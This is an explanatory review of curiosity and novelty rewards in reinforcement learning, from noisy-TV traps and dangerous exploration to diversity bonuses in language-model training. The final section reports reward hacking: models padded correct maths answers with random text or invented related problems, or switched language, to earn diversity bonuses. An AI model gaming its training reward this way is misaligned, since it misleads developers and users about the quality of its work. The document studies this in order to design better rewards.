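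### Separating luck from ignorance afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of someone who bets that a die will land on 6 and loses. The bettor could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die must have shown a number from 1 to 5. Given that fact, anyone who knows the rules can explain why the bet lost, while someone who doesn't would still be puzzled.

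The method accordingly rewards what remains unexplained in hindsight. After each step, one network looks at the outcome and produces a summary z of whatever chance contributed. A second network tries to reconstruct the outcome from the previous state, the action and z. The reward has two terms:

r = c · ‖outcome − reconstruction‖² + log [ p(z | state, action) / p(z) ]

where c is a constant. The first term is small when z contains everything unpredictable about the outcome. On its own it would be useless, because z could simply copy the outcome and the reconstruction would always be perfect. The second term prevents this by penalising the networks, on average, when z depends on the state or action.

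For the lamp, z only needs to record whether the light was on, which is unrelated to anything the agent did, so both terms can reach zero. If z also recorded the painted pattern, it would depend on which corridor the agent was in, and the second term would grow. The networks can bring both terms to zero only by learning the pattern.

Jarrett and colleagues proved that, when c is large enough, the reward is at least the distance between the real transition probabilities and the model's. The reward also reaches zero once the networks are optimal, if they can represent the environment. In practice, a third network estimates the second term and can underestimate it, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

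They added the method to BYOL-Explore, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting learned features of future observations. In the maze described above, the new agent explored everything under all four conditions, including the one where it could produce noise by choosing a particular action. In that condition, the original agent immediately got stuck repeating the action.

In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, the original agent made no progress, while the new one explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions the two did equally well, so the defence did not hurt performance there. These results come from three runs each. On ten difficult Atari games, the new agent scored higher in the large majority, but with only one run per game.

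The new agent also scored far higher in Bank Heist. This is weaker evidence, because the trap in that game can itself raise the score.

### Monitoring learning progress

The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, called Learning Progress Monitoring, tries to measure improvement without the leak that comes from comparing errors on a single outcome. The agent updates its prediction model at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the errors of the previous version typically were for each observation and action. The reward is

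r = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

For the lamp, both versions have an error of 0.25, so the reward is zero. The current error comes from a new outcome the model has not trained on, so training on a coin toss no longer counts as progress.

Because the reward uses the logarithm of the error, it doesn't fade while the error continues to halve, although the later improvements hardly matter. In corridor A the error halves on each visit, so its logarithm falls by 0.69 each time, whether the error drops from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Networks eventually stop improving, and in the digit test the rewards for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 training steps. With predicted noise subtracted instead, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were higher for the random transitions in the meantime.

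The researchers also prove that, under the assumption of independent Gaussian noise and a simplified measure of likelihood, the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but this lower bound does not ensure that an observation with more information always earns a larger reward.

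The paper's first exploration test was a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. It had a noise-free version, a version with a wall of random pixels, and one in which standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. According to the text, the method covered the most ground in all three, with an average of 1,347.6 places. But according to the graph's caption, the best method in the noise-free maze was EDT, a rival that rewards distance from states remembered from the same episode, with 1,276.1 places.

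According to the caption, the new method reached 1,434.0 places in the maze with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 in the maze with photographs. If the overall average is right, it must have reached about 1,268.8 in the noise-free maze, around seven places behind EDT, which is practically a tie. The new method therefore leads only in the noisy mazes.

The MountainCar experiment shows a clearer drawback. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that agents visited, averaged over five runs, without and with the control that triggers noise.

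| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME (a learned distance between successive states) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, four other methods explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring, and disagreement led it by almost 15 percentage points. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring explored the most, but its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so its 6-point lead over disagreement could easily be due to chance. Noise reduced its exploration much less than it reduced the others', partly because it had explored less without noise.

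Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of six comparisons on Atari games in which photographs appeared when the agent chose an idle action. This noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and made almost no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, the best method in Space Invaders without the noise, scored zero with it. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while distillation needed about 50 million.

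### Learning the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang derive noise-floor subtraction from a more ambitious goal, which is to reward an agent at every step for the total fall in its error across everything it has seen so far. Computing this directly would require testing the model on the agent's whole history after each step.

A simple cancellation avoids the work. Suppose the error on one observation is 1 when the agent makes it, and later training brings it down to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.1. The improvements are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9, the first error minus the last. The same holds for every observation. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent can therefore receive the whole amount at the time of the visit:

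r = current error − error at the end of training

The agent's future error isn't available yet, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the error that remains just after each update of the prediction model. It only has to learn how hard a place is to predict, which is easier than predicting what the place looks like.

This means that the method, Curiosity-Critic, subtracts a newer error from an older one, as Learning Progress Monitoring does, but replaces the newer error with a learned average instead of the older one. It also means that early in training the critic's estimate for a learnable place is far above the true noise floor, because the model still makes large errors there.

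If the critic underestimates the noise in some place, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and the extra visits correct the estimate. An overestimate is harder to correct because the reward drops to zero, the agent has no reason to return, and the critic gets no new data from that place. In the experiment, the agent took a random step 30% of the time, which would have helped it recover from such mistakes.

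### The 2026 grid experiment

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on the half-random grid where raw prediction error had trapped the agent. The prediction model receives the agent's row and column and predicts the 200 pixels of that square. The noise floor in the random half is about 7.07. In the learnable half, neighbouring squares show shifted copies of the same pattern, so learning one helps the model predict others.

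Every method used the same prediction model and the same rule for choosing moves, so only the reward differed. The table gives averages over five runs of 35,000 steps. The last column covers the final 5,000 steps.

| Reward | Final error on learnable squares | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Distillation on observations | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
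| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random wandering) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Distillation on grid position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Learned noise floor, separate for each square | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Learned noise floor, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Whether distillation mistook noise for novelty depended on its input. When the input was the random pixels, each visit to the noisy half produced an image that was new to the predictor, and agents ended up there almost permanently. Using the agent's row and column instead made each square familiar after a few visits. This version was the best of the older methods, but it relies on a noise-free description of the agent's location, which a robot with a camera usually lacks.

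One-step learning progress did worse than random wandering. It compares errors on a single outcome, so it has the leak described above. Bhaskara and Wang likewise attribute the poor result to false rewards in the noisy squares. Its error was still well below the error of about 7 that raw prediction error produced.

The result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the high error to time wasted in the noisy half. But agents rewarded by visit counts spent more time in the learnable half than agents that wandered at random, and still finished with more than twice their error. The order of the visits may matter, since training on one part of the grid can disturb what a network has learned about another, but the experiment doesn't test this.

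The neural critic's estimate of the noise in the random half was within 5% of the true level by step 400. Its prediction model reached an error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for distillation on position and 34,400 for one-step progress. The version that kept a separate estimate for each square took 25,300 steps but finished with nearly the same error. Much of the neural critic's speed therefore came from applying what it learned in one square to others.

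The layout of the grid makes this unusually easy, because the critic receives the column number, which alone determines whether a square is random. A world with noise scattered among learnable places would be a harder test. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried larger environments such as Atari games or 3D mazes. They also compared only rewards that need a single prediction model, which excluded disagreement, and did not test the method against Learning Progress Monitoring or the hindsight method.

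### Artificial and natural noise

The methods rank differently from paper to paper. Subtracting predicted noise was the most robust method in its inventors' tests, but in MountainCar it explored the least, even without added noise. Researchers usually tune their own method most carefully, and this one is sensitive to its settings. None of these experiments compares all the methods on the same tasks.

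Most of the noise in these tests is also artificial. Random photographs and pixels look nothing like the rest of the game, have no connection with what came before, and stay equally random throughout. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot watching another robot at work. The other robot's movements are partly predictable, and become more so if the observer works out its task. A method could pass every test with photographs and still misjudge how much there is to learn from such a scene.

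The only evidence from a physical robot concerns disagreement. Pathak and colleagues let a robot arm explore a table with three objects, with disagreement as its only reward. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions touched objects it had not encountered in training, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm rewarded for prediction error.

The two trained arms differed in how they learned as well as in their rewards. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change an action to increase it. The arm rewarded for prediction error had to learn by trial and error, which needs far more data. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference in their results came from ignoring noise.

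## What goes wrong when the novelty is real but useless or dangerous?

An agent that ignores noise perfectly can still spend its time learning things that don't matter. For example, a gallery might hold 10,000 pictures, each made of 200 black or white pixels chosen by coin toss. The pictures never change, so the agent can memorise them.

An agent with a perfect memory gains 200 bits of information from its first look at each picture, or 2 million bits from the whole gallery of 10,000. If the key to the exit is in one of 1,024 drawers, learning which drawer holds it provides only 10 bits, so an agent that maximises information gain would rather look at a single new picture than learn where the key is. Subtracting the noise floor doesn't help, because the floor is zero for a picture the agent can memorise. Rewarding learning progress has the same weakness, since an agent whose error on each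 picture falls from 1 to 0 receives a total reward of 10,000 from the gallery.

Unlike the rewards from static, these rewards eventually run out, but perhaps not before training ends. They may never run out if the agent's model forgets the first pictures while learning the last ones, because the agent can then earn more reward by relearning the first.

### Learnable distractors

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) ran a related test in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting two, three or more pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed.

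One group of agents practised tasks at random. A second group practised mainly the tasks on which their success rate had recently changed, which is a measure of learning progress. A third group did the same, but tasks that the language model GPT-3 didn't judge interesting to people were made 1,000 times less likely to come up. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over ten runs.

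| Choice of tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Success rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 14 | 82 | 78% |

Learning progress steered the agents away from the impossible tasks but not from the boring ones. Agents with a filter for boring tasks even learned more tasks overall, probably because the skills they practised also covered many of the variations. The boring tasks were fairly easy to identify because the researchers had built them as obvious repeats. The filter also worked when they used combinations of tasks or different names for the same task.

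Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define what the gallery lacks. The value of information is

value of information = V(situation, everything learned so far) − V(situation, nothing learned)

where V is the total task reward that an ideal agent would expect from that point on. Memorising the pictures adds nothing to V, while finding the key does. Searching an empty part of a maze also has value, because it leaves less to search. But V depends on the tasks the agent may face. If one of the pictures turns out to be the code for a door, the visit to the gallery was worthwhile, and a designer who doesn't know the future tasks can't rule that out.

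Some rewards for learning favour learning less. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know the results of four coin tosses, so there are 16 equally likely possibilities. It can learn all four results at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a reward of 1.875. Learning a single result gives a reward of 1, so learning three separately gives 3. Information gain ranks the options correctly, with 4 bits for learning all four results and 3 bits for learning three.

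### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed a more worrying habit in agents trained with random network distillation. Once an agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact repeatedly with dangerous obstacles: it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents playing Pitfall! behaved similarly.

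Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. If an agent survives beside the skull for five steps at a time and needs 300 steps to get back there after dying, fewer than 2% of its observations show the skull up close. The predictor is rarely trained on those observations, so the bonus stays high. A record of the bonus during one game fits this explanation. The events that the researchers matched to spikes in the bonus included eight narrow escapes from enemies and four lost lives.

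*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the dance as a version of the noisy-TV problem. But the predictor's task in distillation has a fixed correct answer for every screen. If rarity is the cause, the agent is rewarded for something really unfamiliar, and a method that only removes noise would leave that reward in place.

### Curiosity past "game over"

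Training usually counts rewards only up to the end of a game, so an agent that dies loses any rewards it might have earned later. Burda and colleagues follow this rule for points but keep counting curiosity rewards into the next game. In their large-scale study, they describe death as just another transition, which a curious agent avoids only if it is boring.

They argue that the usual rule, under which a game over ends all future reward, would make a curious agent too cautious. In their example, Alice is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. Suppose the attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the room is worth 10 units of curiosity reward, and staying in safer rooms is worth 4. Under that rule, the attempt would be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she would never try. But Alice can start again after a game over. If what she can still discover after replaying the opening is worth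 3, the attempt is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, and she should try.

Experiments supported this reasoning. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with no task reward found more rooms when curiosity continued past the end of the game, and one run found 21 rooms. Agents with a task reward also found more rooms this way, but their scores were about the same.

Burda and colleagues did not extend the rule to points, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. So their agents mainly lose the points they still expect to earn when they die. An agent that has collected every point it knows how to get has little left to lose, which may be why the dancing starts then.

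The argument for Alice works only if she can start again. If a robot would break when the same attempt failed, the 0.7 × 3 drops out and the attempt is worth only 3, so the robot should stay where it is. A robot that learned in a simulator with restarts would still value the attempt at 5.1. Even 3 is too high, because it leaves out the cost of the robot and any injury to people nearby.

Curious agents tend to avoid dying in games such as Breakout, where death brings back the familiar wall of bricks. If each new game began in a newly generated maze, they would stop avoiding death, because dying would be a quick way to see something new.

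Lidayan and colleagues call how promising a situation is before the agent has learned anything its "value of opportunity". The edge of an icy cliff has a low value of opportunity because of the risk of injury, however much there is to see. Visit counts, prediction error and information gain don't reflect this value. A reward for avoiding surprise does, but in a safe place it can teach an agent to stare at a wall. Designers therefore need separate limits on what an agent may do.

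### When curiosity competes with the task

Curiosity can also make an agent worse at its task. Agents trained on curiosity alone did worse than random in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In Pong, curiosity-only agents controlling both paddles learned to prolong rallies, although a player wins by ending them. The emulator eventually began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the controls. Because one system played both sides, the score was meaningless, so the Pong experiment shows that curiosity rewards long rallies but does not measure a loss of skill.

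Agents with a task reward can have the same problem. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared agents trained on points in 61 Atari games with and without an added distillation bonus. The bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in James Bond. Across all the games, an agent with the bonus outscored one without it 49% of the time.

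A lasting bonus can change which policy is best because, like the random lamp in corridor B, it can be worth more than a distant task reward. Suppose an agent can collect a bonus ε on every step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. The bonus is then worth

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Collecting a bonus of ε at every step forever is worth ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ = 0.995. A task reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so collecting the bonus forever is better than doing the task if ε is more than about 0.003. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses this formula to set a reward for revisiting tiles low enough that collecting it can never be the best strategy. Choosing a low enough bonus is harder with curiosity, because the bonus keeps changing and the designer may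 not know how far away the task reward is.

A bonus may also last longer than its designer intended. To keep the bonus on a consistent scale, Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of how much the total curiosity reward varies. If all the raw bonuses fall by half, the divisor eventually halves too, and the agent receives as much as before. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a similar effect when engineers rescale novelty within each batch of episodes. Small differences between increasingly similar episodes then keep earning rewards even as the agent explores less.

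### Letting the bonus fade

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus to zero on a schedule, so that the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. Chen and colleagues found that a gradually shrinking bonus did better than a constant one across their Atari games. But no single schedule suits every game, and in Carnival the agent needed more exploration near the end of training.

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus that shrank to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The agents apparently still needed the bonus to keep finding points, even though the task reward should in theory have taken over by then.

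### Making the bonus cancel out

Potential-based shaping removes the advantage of going round in circles. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), the potential, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose a room has a potential of 1 and the corridor outside has a potential of 0. Entering the room earns γ, and leaving it on the next step costs 1, which discounting reduces to γ, so the round trip earns nothing. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general theorem that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged. Curiosity rewards don't usually take this form, because the same room becomes less novel over time.

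*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to convert curiosity rewards into a potential-based form. The agent receives its curiosity reward during an episode, then has the full amount subtracted on the last step. This kept agents from settling on bad policies in two small test worlds. An extended version, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), proves that an agent can't exploit the converted reward once it has converged to an optimal policy.

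The method failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored a point. The penalty that cancels the earlier rewards comes so late that it has to be very large. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step and a game lasts 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a final penalty of about 23,000. Cancelling each bonus one step later avoided such large penalties, but agents trained this way still scored less than agents with the ordinary bonus.

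The 2025 paper proposes changing the bonus only where it would alter which action is best. Suppose action A is worth 5 in points and 1 in curiosity, while B is worth 4 in points and 3 in curiosity. The bonus puts B ahead, 7 to 6, so the method cuts B's bonus to just under 2. A version that phases in this correction during training scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The proof that it preserves the best policy assumes accurate estimates of these values, which an agent doesn't have early in training.

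Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on everything the agent has done so far, such as how many different levers it has tried. If the potential can never fall and has an upper limit, it eventually almost stops rising, and after that the bonus can barely affect which policy is best. They tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. This bonus made agents try more levers, but they still settled on the right one. Agents with a bonus for varied choices kept switching between the right lever and others.

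The form of the potential matters too. In MountainCar, the car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach the goal. When the car was rewarded for its current distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using that distance as a potential stopped this but didn't help the car learn. Using the greatest distance so far as the potential got it to the goal sooner. The gallery would also satisfy the theorem's conditions if the potential were the number of pictures memorised, but the agent might have to memorise nearly all 10,000 before the guarantee applied.

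### Protecting the task reward

Chen and colleagues keep the bonus but add a condition. The agent should maximise the sum of points and curiosity only among policies that earn as many points as the best policy for points alone. Since nobody knows that best policy in advance, their method trains two policies together, one for points and one for the mixture

(1 + α) · points + curiosity

If the mixed policy earns fewer points than the other one, α rises and points count for more. If it earns more points, α falls.

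Across the 61 Atari games, agents trained this way outscored agents trained on points alone 65% of the time, compared with 49% for the ordinary bonus. They also beat agents with a fading bonus 59% of the time. In the games where the ordinary bonus helped, the new method did about as well as that bonus. The gains were less consistent when the researchers replaced distillation with inverse-dynamics curiosity. The condition also offers little protection when the policy trained on points alone never scores, because almost every mixed policy then satisfies it.

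In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) later found this weakness in simulated robots. They used 29 tasks where the extra rewards were hints designed by engineers instead of curiosity rewards. The method of Chen and colleagues beat training on the task reward alone, but not training on the hints alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone.

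Lee and colleagues therefore required the mixed policy to do at least as well on the task as a policy trained only on the hints. With this requirement, the method beat training on the hints alone 62% of the time. It also worked with hints written by graduate students, even though two of them had accidentally rewarded a robot for moving away from the cabinet it was supposed to open. The requirement might not help with curiosity. A policy trained on engineers' hints sets a useful minimum because the hints usually point towards the task, but a policy trained on curiosity alone may do worse than random.

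*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) separates the two goals more completely. Several exploring policies learn from intrinsic rewards, and a base policy learns from their experience but is updated only to earn more task reward. This protects the base policy's goal, but it doesn't prevent harm during training, because the exploring policies still have to act in the environment. One of them could drive a real robot off a cliff, for example.

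## How do text and image generators exploit rewards for novelty?

A text or image generator can make its own noise, whereas an exploring agent has to find a source of noise before it can get stuck there. If training rewards a generator for outputs that differ from one another, adding gibberish is an easy way to earn the reward. Developers use such rewards anyway because ordinary training tends to make a generator repeat itself.

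### Why developers reward variety

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 language models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

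The models were capable of more variety, since even the one with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 poems by people. Some of this gap comes from differences in collection size. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers more of the total.

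The poetry study tested only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training made them repetitive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further reinforcement learning with a reward for quality alone, and the average number of distinct answers it gave to a prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

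This kind of training samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. If one answer scores slightly better than the others, each round makes it more common, and the reward does nothing to preserve the alternatives. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained this way to recommend a city to visit, it chose Tokyo 97 times out of 100 (*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*).

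Developers can get more variety without retraining a model by raising its temperature setting, which makes it choose less likely words more often. Chen and colleagues argue that this mostly changes the wording and often lowers the quality. They instead added a diversity bonus to the training reward.

### Correct answers with random endings

Chen and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and used a separate network to embed each answer's meaning. The bonus was high when the embeddings pointed in different directions. They tried this on grade-school maths problems, with a task reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

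The model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started on an unrelated question about sums of powers of 5. This extra text affected the embedding but not the answer check.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the diversity bonus is 0.1 for a standard solution and 0.8 for one with an unrelated ending. A correct standard solution earns 1.1, while a correct solution with the unrelated ending earns 1.8. A wrong answer with that ending earns only 0.8, so training still rewards solving the problem. The model's accuracy could look normal while more of its answers ended in irrelevant text.

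Chen and colleagues multiplied the diversity bonus by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model switched to random text that looked relevant. In one answer, it correctly calculated how many hours a man named Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, then made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved that too. The new problem resembled the prompt but still made the answer different from the other answers.

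The exploit disappeared when a reward model replaced the answer checker. A reward model is a network trained to rate the quality of a whole response. With this reward, the model trained for diversity solved 76.3% of the problems on a single attempt, about the same as the 76.8% for a model trained on quality alone. With ten attempts per problem, the model trained for diversity solved 91.2% and the other 87.9%.

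A reward model can make mistakes that an exact answer checker wouldn't. It might give a high score to a convincing but wrong solution, or to an ending that merely sounds useful, and the generator could learn to exploit those mistakes. Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation of their method.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. It also withholds the diversity bonus from any response whose quality score is below a threshold that varies by prompt. The length penalty discourages long padding, but a response with a short digression could still earn the bonus if its quality score meets the threshold.

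### Two groups of answers can look diverse

Average pairwise distance is a simple measure of diversity, but it can be high even when most answers are duplicates. Suppose a model recommends four cities, A, A, B and B, where A and B are a distance d apart. Four of the six pairs consist of an A and a B, so the average distance is 2d/3. If a third city, C, is equally far from A and B, replacing one B with C raises the average only if C is more than 2d/3 from each. The model may therefore score higher by repeating two very different cities than by adding a third.

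Chen and colleagues used a determinant to avoid this problem. They first make a table L of the similarities between all pairs of answers. With embeddings of length 1, each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, and two answers have a similarity equal to the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For two answers with similarity c, the determinant is

det(L) = 1 − c²

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the answers' embeddings span. It is 1 when the embeddings are at right angles and zero when any two answers are identical, because a duplicate flattens the shape.

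Training uses the logarithm of the determinant, which would be minus infinity for a group with a duplicate. The researchers therefore add 1 to each number on the diagonal of the table L, giving L + I. The following table compares the two measures for four answers, with distance defined as one minus similarity.

| Four answers | Average pairwise distance | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one answer | 0 | 1.61 |
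| Two pairs of duplicates, opposite directions | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Two pairs of duplicates, at right angles | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| Four answers, all at right angles | 1 | 2.77 |

If four answers consist of two pairs of duplicates that point in opposite directions, their average distance is the highest possible for four answers. But their determinant is no higher than that of four copies of one answer, because opposite directions lie on the same line and span no area.

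In the city test, the model trained with pairwise distance recommended New Orleans 48 times out of 100 and Asheville 37 times, with two other cities making up the rest. The model trained with the determinant recommended 11 cities, but still unevenly. It chose Budapest 45 times and seven of the cities only once each.

The determinant can also reward diversity too strongly. When Chen and colleagues added 0.1 instead of 1 to the diagonal, the average quality score on general instructions fell from 6.56 to 3.44. The smaller value widens the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table from 1.16 to 5.88, so diversity counts about five times as much.

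The determinant doesn't prevent padding either. The model that added random text to its maths answers was trained with this measure. Random endings are ideal for increasing the volume because each one can point in a new direction.

*ExTra* avoids the problem of two groups in another way, by comparing each answer only with the most similar answer to the same prompt:

novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any other answer in memory

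A second recommendation of New Orleans would earn almost nothing, no matter how much it differed from Asheville. The memory also includes answers from earlier in training, so the reward for repeating an idea shrinks much as a visit-count bonus does.

### Different words with the same meaning

Li and colleagues found another weakness in measures based on wording. They tested a bonus for the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). On competition maths problems, the model often collected this bonus by writing in another language or reflecting on how difficult the problem was. It solved 22.5% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% for a model trained only on correct answers.

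Their main method, Darling, uses a trained classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each of them has a diversity of 2/3, while a joke unlike all the others has a diversity of 1. The reward is

r = quality × diversity

Multiplying the quality score by the novelty score means that an answer with a quality score of zero earns nothing, however unusual it is. A translation earns no extra reward if the classifier recognises that the meaning hasn't changed.

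A model trained with Darling solved 26.9% of the maths problems on a single attempt. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0%, compared with 53.4% after training for correctness alone. On general prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model gave an average of 5.49 distinct answers after Darling training, slightly more than the 5.28 it gave before. Its answers also did better in quality comparisons than those of the model trained for quality alone.

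The diversity reward was only partly responsible for this variety. Li and colleagues also removed a step in the usual training method that divides each score by the spread of scores within its group. With that step in place, Darling produced 3.35 distinct answers. Removing the step without adding a diversity reward produced only 2.28, so the two changes worked much better together than separately.

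On maths problems, the quality score again depends only on the final answer. A correct solution with an irrelevant ending could earn a higher reward if the classifier treated the ending as a difference in meaning. A better classifier or a quality score that covers the whole response would reduce this risk.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, found that embeddings can also miss real differences. They sorted solutions into cells by their embeddings and planned to reward those in rarely visited cells, as in count-based exploration. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were of little use for identifying new reasoning.

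### Limiting the bonus

Dai and colleagues turned to the model's own probabilities instead. Their bonus B is the average surprisal of the tokens in an answer, so it is high when the model writes something it considered unlikely. To stop the model from trading correctness for strange text, they cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here ω is a weight that shrinks during training, κ sets the cap and α rescales the bonus. Suppose ω = 1, κ = 3, and answers score 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. With the bonus, a correct answer scores between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67, so surprising text can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

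The cap still allows a correct answer to earn more by ending in unlikely text. The bonus can also have a larger effect than the formula suggests, because Dai and colleagues still divide rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose four answers are all correct, and their total rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.3. The average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the rescaled scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Two wrong and two correct answers with no bonus would get the same scores. On easy problems, a small novelty bonus can therefore influence training as much as correctness does on harder ones.

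*ExTra* adds its novelty reward after this rescaling, so the coefficient directly limits the reward's influence. It also rewards novelty only in correct answers, which removes any incentive to vary wrong ones. With this reward alone, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.1% of problems across six maths benchmarks on a single attempt, compared with 47.1% without it. With 16 attempts, the average was 70.6% with the reward and 66.4% without it.

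Rewarding novelty only when the final answer is correct doesn't prevent padding, because the condition ignores the rest of the response. When every sampled answer to an easy problem is correct, novelty provides the only training signal, and the reward doesn't penalize an irrelevant ending. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) restricts the bonus to correct answers and adds a fixed cap, which limits the reward for padding but doesn't eliminate the incentive.

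In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) measured novelty against a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They trained the model on logic puzzles and tested it on difficult maths. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at long calculations, but the model also proposed tentative hypotheses 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. Hypothesising and backtracking matter when the first approach fails.

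Their bonus uses the frozen copy to measure the average surprisal of the 100 least likely tokens in a solution. They leave out the rest because solutions can be 25,000 tokens long, and most tokens are so predictable that an average over all of them would hardly vary. The researchers compare each score with those of the other correct solutions to the same problem, then raise or lower the reward by at most 0.2. Because the copy is frozen, the standard of novelty doesn't shift as the model changes.

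On 100 difficult maths problems with 32 attempts each, the model trained with the bonus solved 36, compared with 29 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Of the 25 problems that only one of the models solved, the bonus model solved 16. That split could easily be due to chance, although the bonus model also made smaller gains on two other difficult benchmarks. The bonus partly restored the lost habits too, returning backtracking to its earlier level and hypotheses to about 60% of their earlier level.

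The bonus lowered accuracy on two of the four puzzles used for training, from 79.5% to 46.0% on Bridges and from 57.0% to 47.0% on Undead. It raised accuracy on the other two.

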